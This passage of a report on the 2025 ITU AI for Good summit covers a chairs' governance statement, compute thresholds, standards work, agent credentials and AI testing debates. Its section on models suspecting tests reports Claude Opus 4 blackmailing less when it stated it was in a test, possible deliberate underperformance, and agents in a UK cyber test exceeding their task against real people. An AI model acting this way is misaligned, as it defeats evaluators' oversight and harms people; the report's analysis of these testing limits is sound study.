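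- Methods of governing (points 1 and 10): governments should move from declarations to practice, with adaptable rules that fit together across borders.
- Trust and powerful systems (points 3, 8 and 9): transparency, technical standards and audits, and the governance of computing power and large models.
- Uses and environmental costs (points 6 and 7): AI should serve fields such as health and farming, and governance should address its use of energy and water.

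Little public evidence shows how the chairs drafted the text. Half an hour after the last panel ended, Al Mesmar read out five of the points almost word for word in the closing session, which Digital Watch's *Closing remarks* (2025) transcribes. He also said he echoed Bouverot's sentiments, although she was running late and had not spoken yet. At least half the statement therefore probably existed before the discussions were over. This is common at conferences, but it may help explain why the points are closer to Bogdan-Martin's three priorities than to the proposals of the frontier AI panel.

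The chairs described the text as a summary that reflects their own "vision", but then wrote that it represents "the commitment of diverse stakeholders". That claim is hard to justify, because stakeholders did not negotiate the text in any of the sessions, and Bachus had just argued against much of what a government might do to carry it out. The chairs also referred to more than ten thousand stakeholders, which seems to be the attendance of the whole summit, but on stage Bouverot spoke of "more than 350 participants".

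### Could anyone apply point 9?

Point 9 of the statement comes closest to addressing frontier AI. In it, the chairs wrote that governing compute (the computing power used to train and run AI) and large models "becomes more important" as models grow more capable. They added that access to compute, risk assessments and accountability frameworks ensure that powerful systems serve the public. Point 9 does not contain the word "should", which appears in seven of the ten points.

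It also combines two aims. Hartley and Kone wanted more people to have access to compute, which mainly requires money and cooperation. Tse wanted limits on the developers with the most compute, which requires obligations.

A usable obligation has to specify who must act, above what threshold, by when, and who checks, as the EU's AI Act does. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model, or of learning that it will. It must then assess and reduce the most serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office supervises compliance, and fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

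The Swiss model from that morning shows how such a threshold works. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The larger Swiss model has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about two-thirds of the threshold. The extra duties would therefore not apply automatically. The measure is crude, because better methods get more capability out of each operation, and regulators will have to revise it. But a developer can tell whether its model exceeds the threshold. The chairs specified none of the four things in point 9, so nobody could comply with it or break it.

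Even in a two-page summary, the chairs could have recorded Tse's red lines, Meserole's published plans or Heikkilä's follow-up checks in a sentence each, as proposals they did not necessarily endorse. *Reflections on AI governance from AI for Good Summit* (2025), published four days later by the African policy institute Research ICT Africa, was more specific. It proposed requiring app providers to build in privacy protection, and turning the Seoul promises into continuous testing, independent audits and public reporting. It did not set thresholds for these measures either, but it described what companies would have to do.

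The statement does not mention existential risk or loss of control, although Tse had raised loss of control that morning. Hinton had also spent much of his interview on it the day before and called for international research institutes to study the problem. The chairs did not explain the omission. It may reflect Bouverot's view, stated on the afternoon panel, that governments should focus on "the risks that are concrete and that we can work on". The chairs may also have wanted to avoid wording that governments would dispute.

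There is still a reasonable case for a text like this. It is an ITU document that covers both the concerns of countries such as Zimbabwe and the governance of large models, and later negotiators can cite it. Vague texts sometimes lead to firm ones. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was not legally binding, and two binding covenants followed in 1966. But governments had negotiated and voted on that declaration, which gave it an authority that a summary by two chairs lacks.

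### From the ten points to the UN's Global Dialogue

ITU reprinted the statement as "Ten Pillars for AI Governance" in its *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), which combines a record of the Dialogue with a survey of governance themes. ITU wrote that the ten points "could serve as an input" to the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In the foreword, Bogdan-Martin formally offered them for that purpose.

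UN member states had agreed to start the Global Dialogue, along with an international scientific panel on AI, in their Global Digital Compact of September 2024. Costa Rica and Spain were leading negotiations on the details months before the 2025 summit. The summit therefore did not cause the General Assembly to create the Dialogue, though the resolution came less than seven weeks later, in August 2025. Clause 6 of the resolution placed the first meeting alongside the 2026 AI for Good summit in Geneva, which is the clearest link between the resolution and the 2025 summit.

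That meeting took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. The EU's diplomatic service reported over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries (EEAS, *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, 2026). The Global Dialogue's mandate is to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and hold open and inclusive discussions, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. This mandate weakens the argument that the ten points feed later negotiations, because ITU offered them to a forum that exists mainly for discussion.

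Some of the subjects did come up again. One group of sessions was about bridging AI divides, which matches points 4 and 5. In the United Nations (2026) transcript, Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme called this a top priority for his organisation. The EU raised AI's consumption of energy and water, as the chairs had in point 6. But these were familiar concerns, and the 2024 compact had already covered help for developing countries. The ten points contain hardly any idea or phrase distinctive enough to trace, so any influence would be difficult to detect.

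Bogdan-Martin had offered the ten points as an input herself, but she did not mention them in *Together for AI for Good*, her keynote the morning after the Global Dialogue closed (Bogdan-Martin, 2026). The EU's account, where one might also expect credit, does not mention them either.

Loss of control, which the chairs had left out, was more prominent in 2026. EEAS reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Global Dialogue that "we may be the last generation able to set the terms" on which people and machines coexist. In her keynote, Bogdan-Martin said that agents might soon build other agents with little or no human oversight, and that some people warn the next AI system could be "the last one we are ever able to control".

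## What the standards and testing sessions produced

Rules against loss of control are of little use unless someone can check whether AI systems follow them. The summit addressed this at the International AI Standards Exchange, which held workshops from 8 July and a main-stage day on 11 July. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* (2025), the official account of the Exchange, lists four key announcements, none of which is a standard. The testing sessions dealt most directly with frontier AI, and experts there disagreed about how much testing can show.

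### How an international AI standard comes about

Three organisations in Geneva share much of the work on international standards. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical and electronic technology, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers most other fields, and ITU covers telecommunications, including network security and video coding. ISO and IEC write general AI standards in a joint committee. Because AI spans these fields, the three also coordinate through the World Standards Cooperation.

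On 10 July, Chris Meserole criticised the slow development of ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. National standards bodies nominated experts, many of them company employees, to write the drafts, and then sent comments. A draft needs the support of two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023. It requires an organisation to assess the risks of its AI, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct faults. Independent auditors can certify that an organisation meets these requirements, and buyers can demand the certificate in contracts. Amazon's cloud division and Anthropic were both certified before the summit.

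Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows officially recognised European standards is presumed to comply with the law. The European standards bodies decided to write a separate standard for this purpose, partly because ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company manage risks to its own goals, whereas the Act protects other people's safety and rights. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also covers a company's procedures and doesn't limit what its models may do, so a certified company could still release a dangerous model.

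Companies can join ITU as members and work alongside governments. A focus group, which is also open to non-members, explores a subject and writes reports. A study group can then turn the results into a standard, which ITU calls a Recommendation. Routine technical texts pass if nobody raises a serious objection during a four-week final review, but governments must formally consider texts with regulatory implications. Consensus makes a standard more acceptable but takes time.

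### The main-stage day

On 11 July the heads of ISO, IEC and the engineers' association IEEE joined ITU's standards director, Seizo Onoe, the UN technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, and a British official, Paul Gaskell. They wanted standards to be written faster and by more countries. These aims conflict, since a larger group usually takes longer to agree. Gaskell also warned against duplication.

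The AI Standards Exchange Database, intended to reduce duplication, is a searchable catalogue of more than 700 standards and technical reports from five bodies. The total includes drafts, so it overstates the number of finished standards. The database links to the documents, some of which users have to buy.

At a roundtable of 100 leaders, some participants doubted that the technology was mature enough to deliver principles such as explainability, which means that people can find out why a system reached a decision. A committee can't standardise a good method until one exists, and the testing workshops faced the same limit.

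Microsoft, the summit's diamond sponsor, also presented a scheme to train 20 million people in AI over two years.

### Marking and detecting AI-made media

Alessandra Sala of the image company Shutterstock presented the summit's two papers on faked media. She chairs a collaboration on media authenticity that ITU, ISO and IEC announced in 2024. Its other participants include Microsoft and the human rights organisation WITNESS. One paper maps more than 35 existing standards. The other draws on a study of policy in 60 countries and gives regulators checklists for preventing, detecting and responding to deceptive media.

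The techniques have different weaknesses:

- **Provenance records.** A camera or editing program attaches a history to a file, computes a short fingerprint of the contents and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can then check whether the file has changed. The signature does not prove that the scene was real, and a screenshot removes the record.
- **Watermarks.** An AI tool hides a signal in the image or sound itself. This is harder to remove, but it works only if the toolmaker cooperates.
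- **Detection software.** This needs no cooperation, but ITU describes a "back and forth war" with people who try to evade it.

### Identifying and controlling AI agents

The workshop on agent security covered the kind of system Meredith Whittaker had warned about on 8 July. Its examples of failure included a smart-home agent that switches off the refrigerator to save energy, and traffic-light agents that worsen congestion because their goals conflict with those of self-driving cars.

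Participants proposed giving each agent a digital credential that links it to its issuer and to the person it acts for. Instead of sharing a password, that person would grant the agent limited permissions and could withdraw them. If the agent delegated work to another agent, each step would leave a cryptographic trace. Such a system would help establish who is responsible after something goes wrong, but an agent with a valid credential could still misread its instructions or follow hidden ones.

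Workshop participants also predicted a "crisis of review". Agents produce work faster than people can check it, so the responsible person either becomes a bottleneck or approves everything. Attackers could make this worse by flooding the person with requests for approval. One proposed solution was to set the constraints in advance, as civil engineers do. The agent would need a model of the system it acts on, a definition of safe behaviour within that model, and evidence that its action meets the definition. Building codes are precise enough for this, and software already checks some designs against them, but a rule such as "do not manipulate the user" would be much harder to define precisely.

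The participants disagreed on whether to start writing formal standards immediately or to let the industry settle on an approach first. Starting early could prevent incompatible systems, but it could also lock in a poor design. ITU's security study group planned two technical reports on AI security for December 2025.

### Robots

A workshop earlier in the week covered embodied AI, which acts through a physical body such as a robot. Speakers stressed that a robot's actions can be irreversible, unlike most digital output. Robots also depend on networks and on the companies behind them. Operators controlling robots on another continent reported delays of two to three seconds, and a children's robot called Boxy stopped working when its maker closed. Participants asked for tests that resemble real conditions, because robots trained in simulation often encounter situations the simulation did not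 include.

ITU has finished several robot standards, but they cover only narrow uses, such as inspecting telecoms equipment and delivering goods. Its general requirements and benchmark for embodied AI were still drafts.

### What was finished and what was only announced

| Item | Status at the time of the summit's report |
|---|---|
| ITU standards for telecoms inspection robots (M.3367, M.3167.1) | Finished standards, published in April 2023 and March 2025 |
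| ITU requirements and benchmark for embodied AI | Drafts |
| AI Standards Exchange Database | In operation; a catalogue |
| Two papers on media authenticity | Published; a survey and policy guidance |
| Two ITU technical reports on AI security | In preparation |
| Global Initiative on AI for Food Systems | Announced; a partnership |

The food initiative brings ITU together with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, the World Food Programme and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. It takes over from an earlier ITU focus group on digital agriculture and aims to help small farmers in particular through shared technical frameworks and practical tools. The launch did not commit anyone to a standard, though the initiative may eventually lead to some.

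### The testing workshops

The speakers at the workshop of 8 July included Robert Trager of Oxford, Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, and staff of the Japanese and UK government institutes that test advanced AI. Four research groups presented quite different approaches:

- Princeton University tests self-driving systems on unfamiliar data, because many models do well in the laboratory and then fail on the road.
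- The University of California, Berkeley, attacks language models in various ways to find out which safeguards fail.
- TNO, a Dutch research organisation, is developing a security assessment for the Dutch government and reported a lack of openly available tools.
- Atlas Computing, a non-profit, presented a design for AI chips that enforce safety rules. Governments or companies could jointly update the rules through an encrypted channel.

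Unlike the others, the chip proposal would control how people use computing power rather than test a model. It could help enforce an agreement between states that distrust one another, if they trust the chips.

Participants named fairly basic gaps in AI testing. ITU compares buying an AI system with buying a car from a dealer who promises that it is fast and safe but gives no figures. Most benchmarks measure accuracy or speed and leave out rare dangerous cases and long-term planning. Laboratories use different definitions and procedures, so they can't easily repeat each other's tests. Japan and the UK had jointly tested whether safeguards work in languages other than English, and found that countries' different risk thresholds complicate such work. Models may also change every week, so an annual certificate soon goes out of date.

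At the open dialogue on 9 July, three groups discussed skills, technical standards and institutions. They said that many testers have little or no access to the models, and that emerging economies often lack the capacity to test. The participants agreed to keep talking and proposed technical reports on test environments, procedures and risk management. They also suggested preparatory work towards standards, possibly in an ITU focus group. One group wanted a regular dialogue on testing the security of frontier models. These steps are sensible, but ITU's account of the dialogue lists no deadlines and nobody responsible for them.

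### "Can we test for trust?"

Trager took these questions to the main stage on 10 July. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, was the most pessimistic panellist. He described the science of aligning AI with human values and controlling it as "mostly non-existent", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Can we test for trust?* (2025).

Yampolskiy argued that finding and fixing two bugs does not prove that no others remain. Testers also have to list the dangers they are looking for, and a system smarter than they are could do something not on the list. He said mathematical proof does not provide certainty either, because the program or person checking the proof can make mistakes, and so can whoever checks the checker.

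Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that measures the capabilities and risks of AI systems, said that in the meantime companies choose a dangerous capability, decide which test result would show that a model has it, and state what they will do in that case. For example, if a model enabled biology undergraduates to make a weapon they could not otherwise make, the company might need tighter security and a reliable way to block such requests. Painter acknowledged that these policies are voluntary and differ between companies. He also warned against assuming that developers have a safe design to test against. He said some tests only detect when an alarming capability arrives.

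Painter and Yampolskiy therefore agreed that current tests do not establish safety, but they differed over what is still worth doing. Painter's approach is useful for dangers that people can already name, and it gives a company a reason to prepare before the capability arrives. Yampolskiy is right that a list of such dangers will never be complete, but an incomplete list is much better than none. His point about checkers is weaker, because a small proof-checking program is far easier to inspect than a large neural network. The remaining doubt about the checker can become very small, and the harder task is stating what the proof should show.

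The other panellists wanted to change what people test. Boulbaba Ben Amor of the Abu Dhabi company Inception said testers should examine whole products, including the safeguards around a model, and that hospitals and schools need different benchmarks. Rachel Adams of the Global Center on AI Governance objected that model developers often write the benchmarks too, and that a few rich regions test on behalf of the world. Anja Kaspersen of IEEE, who had worked on arms control, wanted to replace broad words such as "trust" with narrow properties that people can check. She also said systems can pass technical checks and still fail under real conditions.

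### When a model suspects a test

Tests sample a model's behaviour, and testers can use statistics to work out how much a sample proves. Suppose a model fails each task independently with probability *p*. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so after 10,000 tests without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03 per cent.

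Self-driving cars suit this kind of reasoning because injuries are easy to count and human drivers provide a comparison. Waymo told the summit that its cars had driven more than 50 million miles, with 92 per cent fewer injuries to pedestrians than human drivers, though these are the company's own figures. The risk of extinction can't be measured by counting failures, because even one would be unacceptable.

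The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which is doubtful for frontier models. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail far less often when it stated that it was in a test, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test in 96 per cent of cases.

In the worst case, a model would behave well whenever it suspected a test. Of 10,000 tests without a failure, only the 400 that aroused no suspicion would then be informative. The upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 0.03 to 0.75 per cent, or from 300 to 7,500 failures in a million real tasks. Even that limit could be too low, because those 400 tests may not resemble real use. But a model that considers the possibility of a test does not necessarily change its behaviour, so the true effect could be much smaller. Testers can't determine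 from the results alone whether the model's behaviour changed. Tests of dangerous capabilities have a similar weakness, because a model could do badly on purpose.

More realistic tests are an obvious remedy, but they can be dangerous. In a 2026 cyber test by the UK institute, AI agents with internet access went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had given the agents this access to match the tools of a real attacker. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, then resumed most testing around the end of September with tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring.

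Another remedy is to monitor the model after release. Developers often have one AI system review another's actions and the reasoning it writes while planning. But AISI reported in December 2026 that several properties that make this possible are weakening. Yampolskiy's verdict of "mostly non-existent" was too sweeping, given how much testers have learned about particular failures. Still, the evidence since the summit has mostly supported him on whether anyone can verify that a frontier model is safe.

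### What became of the proposals by 2026

The work on agents advanced the most visibly. At the 2026 summit, ITU announced a Focus Group on Agentic AI to develop frameworks for agents' digital identity and accountability for their behaviour. The group's work follows directly from the subjects of the 2025 workshop. A focus group is the exploratory stage of ITU's process, so a standard is probably not close.

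Progress on testing is harder to see. ITU put AI testing and benchmarking on the programme again in 2026, among the "frontier challenges". At the UN's Global Dialogue that July, a co-chair said that the world did not need more AI principles but "a common way to prove they're being implemented", according to the United Nations transcript. Workshop participants had asked for much the same thing a year earlier. Some of the more concrete work came from a national body, the UK institute, which published technical guidance in October 2026 on gaps in how developers evaluate frontier models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*).
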